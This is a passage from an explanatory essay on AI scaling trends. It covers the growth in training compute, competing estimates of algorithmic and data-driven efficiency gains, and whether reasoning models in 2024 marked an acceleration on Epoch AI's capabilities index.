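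Epoch then compared several ways of describing the growth since 2010: a single straight line, a line with a bend, a line with a jump, and a curve that keeps getting steeper. It scored each on how closely it fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity. For notable models as a whole, no alternative scored reliably better than the single line, which represents growth of 4.1 times a year. For frontier models, a bend or a jump clearly scored better. Epoch preferred the description in which growth slowed to 4.2 times a year after 2018, although the bend could plausibly fall between late 2016 and August 2019.

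That result excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers growth after the bend to a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch considered them poor examples of modern AI because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. They were also extreme outliers near the end of OpenAI's period, which made its trend steeper, and near the start of the Large-Scale Era, which made that trend flatter.

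The third era therefore no longer stands out as a separate group of systems. The only remaining sign of it is a possible slowdown at the frontier, whose date is uncertain. The second era is much better supported, since training compute grew from 2010 to 2024 at nearly the same rate as the 4.3 times a year that Sevilla and colleagues had found for ordinary systems up to 2022.

Training compute for language models, which matter most for general-purpose AI, grew by a factor of about 9.5 a year from the invention of the transformer in 2017 to May 2024. Epoch attributes much of this growth to catching up. Language models at first used far less compute than the largest game-playing systems and reached the same level around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. After that, training compute for the ten largest language models grew about fivefold a year.

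The rate has continued since. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a range of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. Among the five largest models at any time, the total increase is about 10,000-fold.

| Analysis | Systems | Period | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
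|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older well-known results | 1959–2012 | About 24 | 1.4× |
| OpenAI | Well-known large runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 | 4.1× |
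| Epoch AI | Frontier models, without the two AlphaGo outliers | 2018–2024 | 5.8 | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 | 5× |

Comparing individual models gives a rougher estimate of growth. In mid-2026, the largest training run that Epoch knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats New York Times figures from October that put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP and GPT-1, from 2018, at 1.8 × 10¹⁹. That is a 50-million-fold increase in eight years, or about ninefold a year. But GPT-1 was small even for its time. Growth since GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, is a little under fourfold a year.

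*Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, gets a similar figure from hardware. It compares the 24,000 or so chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a site in Abilene, Texas, planned to hold at least 400,000 much faster chips in 2026. Raw computing speed grows about 160-fold over the four years, or 3.55 times a year. That rate leaves out the length of training runs, which Epoch AI found had been growing 1.4 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives almost exactly Epoch's fivefold growth.

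A company's latest flagship model also no longer reliably comes from its largest training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

### Who decides which systems count

All these trends depend on which systems are included. Sevilla and colleagues included a system if it had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major improvement on earlier results or a notable use. They relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to collect citations.

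By 2026 the rules had changed. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* accepts models with at least 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, record performance or historical significance, and others at the discretion of Epoch's staff. A model can now also qualify through its training cost alone, if that exceeds both $1 million and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. This selects models partly by the quantity under study, and the minimum cost can rise as the most expensive model gets more expensive. Once somebody has spent $500 million on a run, for example, a model must cost more than $5 million to qualify by cost alone.

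Neither the 2022 study nor the 2024 update listed a cost rule, so such a rule can't explain their results. It also has little effect on the trend for the ten largest runs, nearly all of which would qualify anyway. But it is a reason to be careful with newer trends that cover all notable models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will pass various compute thresholds, warns that this kind of selection should be taken into account. Epoch AI thinks the true number of models well below the frontier could easily be four times what it projects from its data.

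Another problem is that the sample of old systems is small and selective. Only 215 of the roughly 3,500 models in the database in June 2026 dated from before 2010, and Epoch had found those mainly in textbooks and reviews, which cover the systems that later authors thought worth remembering. Sevilla and colleagues expected that a fuller sample would add more low-compute experiments from recent years than from early ones, since old papers are harder to find, and that this would slightly lengthen the estimated doubling time before 2010.

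The database also includes only systems that learn from data, which excludes programs such as SHRDLU and XCON, whose rules people wrote by hand. The long, slow trend before 2010 therefore describes only machine learning, at a time when most AI researchers were working on other approaches. It can't confirm or refute an "age of algorithms" in symbolic AI.

### From a trend to a cause

A bend in a fitted line shows when growth in training compute changed, but not why. Epoch suggests that before the slowdown around 2018, researchers had been using far less compute than they could get, so for some years they could scale up quickly by adding graphics cards. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer. Epoch says it isn't confident in this explanation. Sevilla and colleagues, who had also noticed slower growth among very large systems, listed a global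 chip shortage, limited budgets and unpublished models as possible reasons.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the increase in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and finds that since 2018 the biggest contribution at the frontier has probably come from using more chips at once. A more detailed breakdown by Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to additional chips for the ten largest models and 48% for the five largest. The rest came from longer training and faster chips.

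Algorithms, as well as infrastructure, helped to make this trend possible. OpenAI's four original eras partly reflected how many chips a training method could use. Between 2014 and 2016, adding more chips to a run brought diminishing returns. Methods that spread the work across more chips, such as processing huge batches of examples at once, then raised the limit, as did specialised chips and faster connections between them. Without those methods, companies would have had less reason to buy the chips.

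An important idea can also appear without a visible change in the record of training compute. OpenAI listed the 2017 transformer paper among recent results that used only modest compute, about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, published the same year, used almost 20,000 times as much. Yet nearly all the language models that now set records for training compute are transformers.

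## How much of the progress came from algorithms?

The record of training compute doesn't show how much ideas such as the transformer contributed, so researchers estimate this with the compute-equivalent gain, the measure applied to the digit network in the first section.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define a new method's compute-equivalent gain as a function of the compute used. If the new method needs C / f(C) FLOP to produce a model as good as the old method produces with C FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain at C is f(C).

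Suppose the old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs 10¹⁷, a 10-fold gain. For a harder target, the old method might need 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one 2 × 10¹⁸, a 50-fold gain. The new method is a scale-dependent improvement, because the gain depends on the size of the training run. Most estimates of algorithmic progress have assumed that a method's gain is the same at every scale, so one number can describe it.

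### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. The tests measure how well a model predicts the next word, and the score, called the loss, is lower for better predictions. Ho and colleagues then fitted a formula in which the loss depends on the number of weights N and the amount of training text D:

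loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Ho and colleagues accounted for better algorithms by assuming that each weight and each word of training text counted for more every year, so that a 2023 model behaves like an older one with more weights and more text. Their best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. In the version published at NeurIPS, they gave a 90% range of 2 to 22 months.

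Continued from 2014 to 2023, this trend amounts to a gain of about 22,000. (Gundlach and colleagues quote the same figure for 2012 to 2023.) Training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, or 17 million-fold according to a chart in the NeurIPS version. Because the two gains multiply, their logarithms add up, and each one's share of the total is easy to work out:

- algorithms: log 22,000 ≈ 4.3, or 38%
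- compute: log 17,000,000 ≈ 7.2, or 62%

The split is less exact than it looks, because the same paper's figures for the growth in compute are inconsistent. Its text puts the growth at about a million-fold, but the rate it cites, a doubling every six months, would give only about 260,000-fold in nine years. The share for algorithms rises to 42% with the first figure and 44% with the second, so compute still accounts for the larger part.

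Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in the models' predictions directly, using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, better use of data accounted for 24% of the improvement, and more weights and more text accounted for the rest. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, its share was only 7%. They saw no slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer, so they think the share fell because spending on compute had grown rapidly.

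They also looked for a speed-up by comparing the rate of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was somewhat faster after each date, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they did not consider it strong evidence of an acceleration. Algorithms therefore show no trend break as clear as the one in training compute around 2010, although the data were too sparse to detect a modest one.

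Ho and colleagues had doubts about their own figure of 22,000. It is an extrapolation, because no two models in their data differed in efficiency by nearly that much. They also warned that some methods might help only large models, and that they could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the formula treats all laboratories as equally good in any given year. Some have better methods, which affects how much data and compute they choose to use. If the best laboratories use less data than their rivals, models trained on little data will look surprisingly good, so the fitted formula will understate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best laboratories use the most data, the formula will attribute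 too little to the passage of time. In Whitfill's simulations, which assumed a moderate correlation in each direction, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

Some evidence suggests that the error made progress look too fast. The exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so their estimate could be about nine times too high. Compute requirements would then have halved every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Six years is probably too slow, since later experiments found faster progress even in very small models.

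### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, in which they put one part back to its older form and measured how much more compute the model then needed. A newer rule for adjusting the weights gave a 1.67-fold gain, and rescaling the numbers inside the network earlier in each layer gave 1.87. A better way of marking word order gave 1.44, and a new function for adjusting each unit's output gave 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the weight adjustments made almost no difference.

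Even these gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains together, including the gain from adopting the transformer, and got a factor of 21.7. When they made all the changes at once, they measured a gain of only 7.9 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would work worse there than in the car it was built for, so the swap would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

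They then added estimates from other research for three improvements they had not tested. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word, might double efficiency. Better training text might triple it, and better ways of splitting text into pieces might improve it by another factor of 1.6. The total gain came to about 76-fold, leaving a gap of roughly 290-fold.

Scale could explain most of that gap. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM processes text one word at a time, carrying a running summary forward. A transformer can directly use every earlier word in the passage, and it processes all the words in parallel during training. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 20 or 30 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer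 to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

The fitted curves show how the gap grows. No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss is unavoidable. The rest fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the transformer. To match an LSTM trained with C FLOP, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to

C^(0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.72,

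and its compute-equivalent gain grows in proportion to C^0.28. Each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles.

The later refinements, by contrast, seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any size, since a transformer with 2017-style parts had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide extra compute between training a bigger network and training on more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using it mostly for bigger networks. For ten times the compute, their formula gives a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that both should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2, and used the finding to train a model called Chinchilla. The earlier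 advice was nearly right for the small networks that OpenAI had tested but became increasingly wasteful as training runs grew.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the trend for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the gain on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing network size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
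| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, and the total makes up about four-fifths of Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than that estimate, a gap that Gundlach and colleagues think better data or many small innovations might fill.

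### Why the split has no single value

If a method is worth far more at large scale, the division of credit between algorithms and compute depends on the order in which they are added. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from all the new methods at about 20. (Moore's law would deliver more than that, about 32-fold, in ten years.) At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 1.3 million times as much compute, the gain is 3,360. Going from the old methods at the smaller scale to the new methods at the larger one is therefore worth

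1.3 million × 3,360 ≈ 4.4 billion

times as much compute with the old methods. There are two ways to divide this:

- Change the methods first, while runs are small. The new methods contribute a factor of 20, or 13% of the gain on a log scale, and more compute contributes the rest.
- Increase the compute first, using the old methods. Changing the methods afterwards contributes a factor of 3,360, or 37%.

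Both calculations are correct. They differ because part of the gain required both the new methods and the extra compute. Averaging the two results, as Shapley values do, gives 25%, but that is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't measure a separate cause.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't improve relative to ordinary transformers because they are always exactly twice as efficient. Nobody discovers a new algorithm in this example. The gain over LSTMs grows only because the transformer, invented in 2017, has a larger advantage at larger scales.

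If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured algorithmic progress up to 2023 came from one design change, and companies got most of its value by buying more chips. This weakens both the case for calling the years after 2012 an age of compute in which algorithms merely helped and the case that algorithms kept pace with hardware through a steady stream of ideas.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agree that the usual model, in which capability is algorithmic quality multiplied by compute, is wrong. They give an extreme alternative. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, then

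capability = min(A, T) × T.

Better algorithms help here only until A reaches T, after which they don't help without more compute. This matters for the debate over whether AI that automates research could speed up its own development.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the growth in compute may have influenced which methods were developed. Developers were increasing their compute, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale and little chance to test others at the frontier. If chips had been scarce, researchers might have found better methods for small runs instead. The experiments on LSTMs and transformers can't rule this out, because they compare only methods that people developed.

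### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The 3,360-fold figure depends on extrapolating results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Anson Ho, the first-named researcher on the 2024 study, called this extrapolation heroic in a February 2026 reassessment for Epoch AI. The relationship between the gains and scale could change in larger models. Ho was discussing an earlier version of the experiments, which gave a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The estimate has therefore changed considerably between versions, although the current one also stops at a lower level of compute.

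Gundlach and colleagues tested how much small errors in the exponents would change the total gain. With the curves fixed to match the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller. Without that constraint, the range is 17 to 2.16 million. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total. The finding that a few changes produced most of the gain is therefore much more certain than any estimate of its size.

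Another weakness is that researchers spent years learning how to train transformers at different sizes, but hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap between the two. Similarly, experts long thought that a simple rule for adjusting a transformer's weights was much worse than the newer one, but a 2025 study found settings that made it perform almost as well.

The experiments may also have favoured the LSTM, because they used passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words). The transformer's ability to look back directly at earlier words helps more in long texts, where the LSTM's running summary can lose more information. Ho and colleagues had noted that tests on passages of over 1,000 tokens might show a bigger advantage for transformers. They estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2 in the first version of their paper and 9.6 in the NeurIPS version, far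 below 352, but their formula assumed that the transformer reduced the loss by a fixed percentage at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, and they left out post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Neither omission affects the comparison between LSTMs and transformers much, but both matter for any claim about AI progress as a whole.

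### How much is really better data?

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers once trained models on web pages with little filtering, but they now select pages carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate more. Ho points out that the data company Surge AI had over $1 billion in revenue, which suggests that AI developers consider good data valuable.

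Distillation uses data from existing models by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of its training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction, but it excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also can't explain the performance of the best model of its day, unless that model learned from a better one that its developer had kept private.

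In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment that separates progress in building and training models from progress in the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

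At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. Improving both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Here too, multiplying the separate gains would exaggerate the combined progress, giving 44-fold.

The experiment is good evidence that data contributed more than recipes in small models after 2019, but this could be different at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so they gain a lot from strict filtering. Very large models need so much text that strict filtering can leave too little. Patel and Han also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A comparison of small runs wouldn't measure that benefit. The two experiments don't conflict,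 because they cover different periods. Patel and Han's starts in 2019 with GPT-2, after the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the other ends before 2025.

Wu and colleagues start a data phase in 2024, by which they mean a period when data is the main obstacle. If data was this important from 2019, that phase leaves out several years in which better data produced much of the progress, since an input can produce large gains before it becomes scarce.

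Millidge thought that progress from 2022 to 2024 came mostly from larger models and more data, but that algorithms had begun to matter more by 2025. Large companies were adopting bigger changes to the transformer, such as DeepSeek's more efficient way of attending to earlier words, and Muon, a new rule for updating a model's weights, was becoming more popular.

### From 1.3 to 60 times a year

Recent estimates of the annual gain vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the high end. It covered models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of ability, drew a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute. The median slope implied that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implied about 60-fold. Both figures include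 gains from post-training.

Catch-up progress means matching a level of ability that another developer has already reached, but with less compute. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier because followers can copy known methods and distil existing models. Trends fitted to only a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho notes that this pair alone would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

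The choice of target also affects the measured rate of progress in image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, found that the compute needed to label 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly halved every 7.7 months. At 88%, near the best performance of the time, it halved every 0.7 months, more than ten times as fast.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, combined many tests into one scale to avoid relying on any single test. Its main method estimated a sixfold gain a year, according to Ho's summary, but direct comparisons between models gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold. Most of the models it used as starting points had similar amounts of training compute, so the study could not test whether the gains depended on scale.

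Ho's own best guess in 2026 was about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found this hard to believe because the two designs don't look different enough to explain it. Ho attributes the difference in efficiency to better data and to methods that help more at larger scale, but isn't sure the two together are enough.

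Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the lowest estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core training method have probably added up to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts better data, longer passages, hardware-specific tuning, and changes such as training on human feedback in separate categories.

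Byrnes also warns against double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their top speed, but when it buys more, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the speed falls to 40%. If engineers restore it to 60%, the company may count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that this explains part of the fourfold yearly gain estimated by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. This is hard to check without Anthropic's records, and Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models.

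Byrnes applied the accounting to nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes's rough breakdown is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better training methods, 2.5-fold from tuning for the hardware and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, but they show how the cost could fall that much with modest progress in algorithms.

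| Estimate | Years | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2018–2026 | Core training methods, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla | Under about 1.3× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2019–2025 | Methods and data, in small models | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Methods, extrapolated to large models | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Methods and data, for predicting text | 2.8× |
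| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent models | Mostly pretraining, on many benchmarks | 6× |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Recent models | All training, including data and post-training | 10× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including post-training | 16–60× |

The estimates are roughly higher when they include more kinds of improvement. The lower ones are also mostly based on text prediction or easy questions, while the higher ones use benchmarks that developers may train their models to do well on. Progress may also have sped up after 2023, but the table can't show this because the estimates for recent years include more kinds of improvement.

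These differences are big enough to change whether algorithms or compute contributed more to progress. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Compared with that growth, Byrnes's 1.3-fold gain would give algorithms about 14% of the yearly improvement on a log scale, and Ho's tenfold gain would give them 59%. Much of the gap between the two shares depends on whether data and post-training count as algorithms.

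## Did a new period begin with reasoning models in 2024?

The biggest recent change in post-training came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Baciak and colleagues start an epoch with these two models. AI scores on mathematics and programming tests have risen faster since 2024 than before, but it is less clear that reasoning models started the speed-up.

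To train a reasoning model, developers give an ordinary language model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass tests. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the steps in the two successful attempts become slightly more likely and those in the other six slightly less likely. Over many problems, the model learns to write out more steps, check them and start again when an approach fails. DeepMind had already used this method, called reinforcement learning, for Go.

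Writing out more reasoning before answering helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token and can use earlier tokens to produce later ones. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer does far more computation than one that answers immediately.

Earlier post-training had relied heavily on people's examples and judgements. A computer can mark answers to maths problems without human help, so the amount of practice a model gets on them depends much more on compute.

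### A new algorithm or a new use of infrastructure?

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's models, then used the curve to calculate how much compute GPT-4o, the ordinary model that o1 was probably built on, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. The gains on two sets of maths problems were also roughly tenfold. Training o1 had probably taken less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o, so by this measure reasoning was a large algorithmic advance.

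Part of the gain, however, came from compute used after training. Users of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can turn its long reasoning off, which helps to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. Epoch AI assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, and again found a gain of about tenfold, though the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times. The training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, a little over threefold each. Even with long reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two or three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning it on multiplied that number by another 10 to 20.

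Using more compute per answer changes the balance between training and inference. After processing 150,000 images, the digit network from the first section had used as much compute for inference as for training. If each image took 20 times as much calculation, the two would be equal after 7,500 images.

These estimates are rough because they depend on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The fitted curve also ignores other improvements in algorithms, and this omission may make the gain from reasoning look too small.

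Reasoning training also soon began to use a large amount of compute. In notes to its data, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much compute as pretraining. A slide from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 that July implied that the two stages used equal amounts, but Epoch thinks the true figure for Grok 4 was between 10% and 100%.

The change in 2024 was therefore a new algorithm that gave companies two more ways to use infrastructure: longer practice during training and longer thinking afterwards. Like the transformer, it became more valuable as companies bought more chips. Faster growth in training runs probably does not explain the speed-up, because training compute for frontier language models had been growing at about the same rate since 2020.

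### A bend in the index

Most of the evidence for a speed-up comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merged 41 benchmarks into one scale by mid-2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply it rises for a given benchmark. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores together, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

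Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

In December 2025, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the index. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record since December 2021, trying 5,000 dates for the bend between them. The best fit placed the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

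A line with a bend scored better than a single straight line on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on one measure and 80% on the other. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. For example, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then have doubled every five.

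The slower rate before the bend is based on only six of the 17 records, and four of those came within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022. The index rose by almost 15 points in those weeks and by only 8 in the following two years. Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, but found that leaving them out made no substantial difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also from Epoch AI and the same year, had fitted a single straight line to the records, with a slope of about 13 points a year on the index's present scale.

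### Why the bend came before o1

The bend falls five months before the first reasoning models. Even the end of its 90% range, 19 August 2024, is too early.

The method probably explains some of this, because it forced the two lines to meet and so couldn't show a sudden jump. In September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. Extended backwards, the reasoning line would cross the other in early February 2024. If scores jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, lines forced to meet could therefore bend months too early.

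It is also hard to tell from the data whether the bend came in April or September. The two joined lines account for 96.5% of the variation in the 17 records if the bend is on 8 April, and 96.0% if it is on 12 September.

One of the records also seems to have the wrong date. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a score of 132 in May 2024 in the December data, but in the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, a May version has 127 and a September version has 133. Replacing that record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, moves the best date for the bend to 13 May and barely changes the two rates.

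A better argument against o1 as the starting point is that ordinary models were already improving faster before it. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus raised the record by 0.3 points. Less than four months after that, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added another 3.5 points, a pace of about 11 a year. Ordinary models kept up that pace until February 2025, when GPT-4.5 reached 137.6. The average of 6 points a year combines a year of almost no progress with a year of rapid progress, so comparing it with 14 exaggerates how much faster reasoning models improved.

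METR's measurements, as listed by Epoch AI, support the same conclusion. The best version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 9 minutes in November 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 19 minutes in June 2024. The reasoning model o1-preview reached 22 minutes that September. Six weeks later, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still without long reasoning, reached 30 minutes.

The earlier speed-up has several possible explanations. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that other companies needed a year to catch up. Its score is also uncertain, with a 90% range of 121 to 130, and if the true score was lower than estimated, progress stalled less than it appeared to. Developers may have used reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they trained models to reason at length. Better training data could also have contributed.

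The two groups of models also overlap. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained V3, an ordinary model, partly on the output of an early version of its reasoning model R1. For simplicity, the September 2026 analysis counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its line for ordinary models ends in February 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, four months before a separate "Thinking" version, and it scored 140.6. Counted as an ordinary model, Kimi K2 would have extended that line at about the pace of the previous year.

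The case for starting a new period in September 2024 is stronger if periods are defined by methods. Since then, every model to set an overall record on the index has been a reasoning model. The closest parallel is AlexNet's effect on computer vision.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the speed-up more thoroughly. It used four measures, which were the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from maths tests, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code. It fitted eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, a line with a bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves that steepen steadily. One of the steepening curves, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.

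The researchers tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. They fitted the curves to the data up to a certain date, compared the predictions with the following six months of data, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in values for the days between releases, because companies that release models more often can otherwise appear to be progressing faster.

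Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

That result depends partly on hindsight. The researchers knew in 2026 that reasoning models had done well, but somebody fitting curves in June 2024 would not have known to put them in a separate group. Several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures. If progress has been accelerating smoothly, 2024 is not a boundary between periods. Epoch AI says the data can't determine the growth rate precisely.

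The three measures are also not fully independent. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, counts towards both the ECI and the maths index. The ability estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Agreement among the measures is good evidence that a few kinds of ability improved faster, but weaker evidence that AI in general did.

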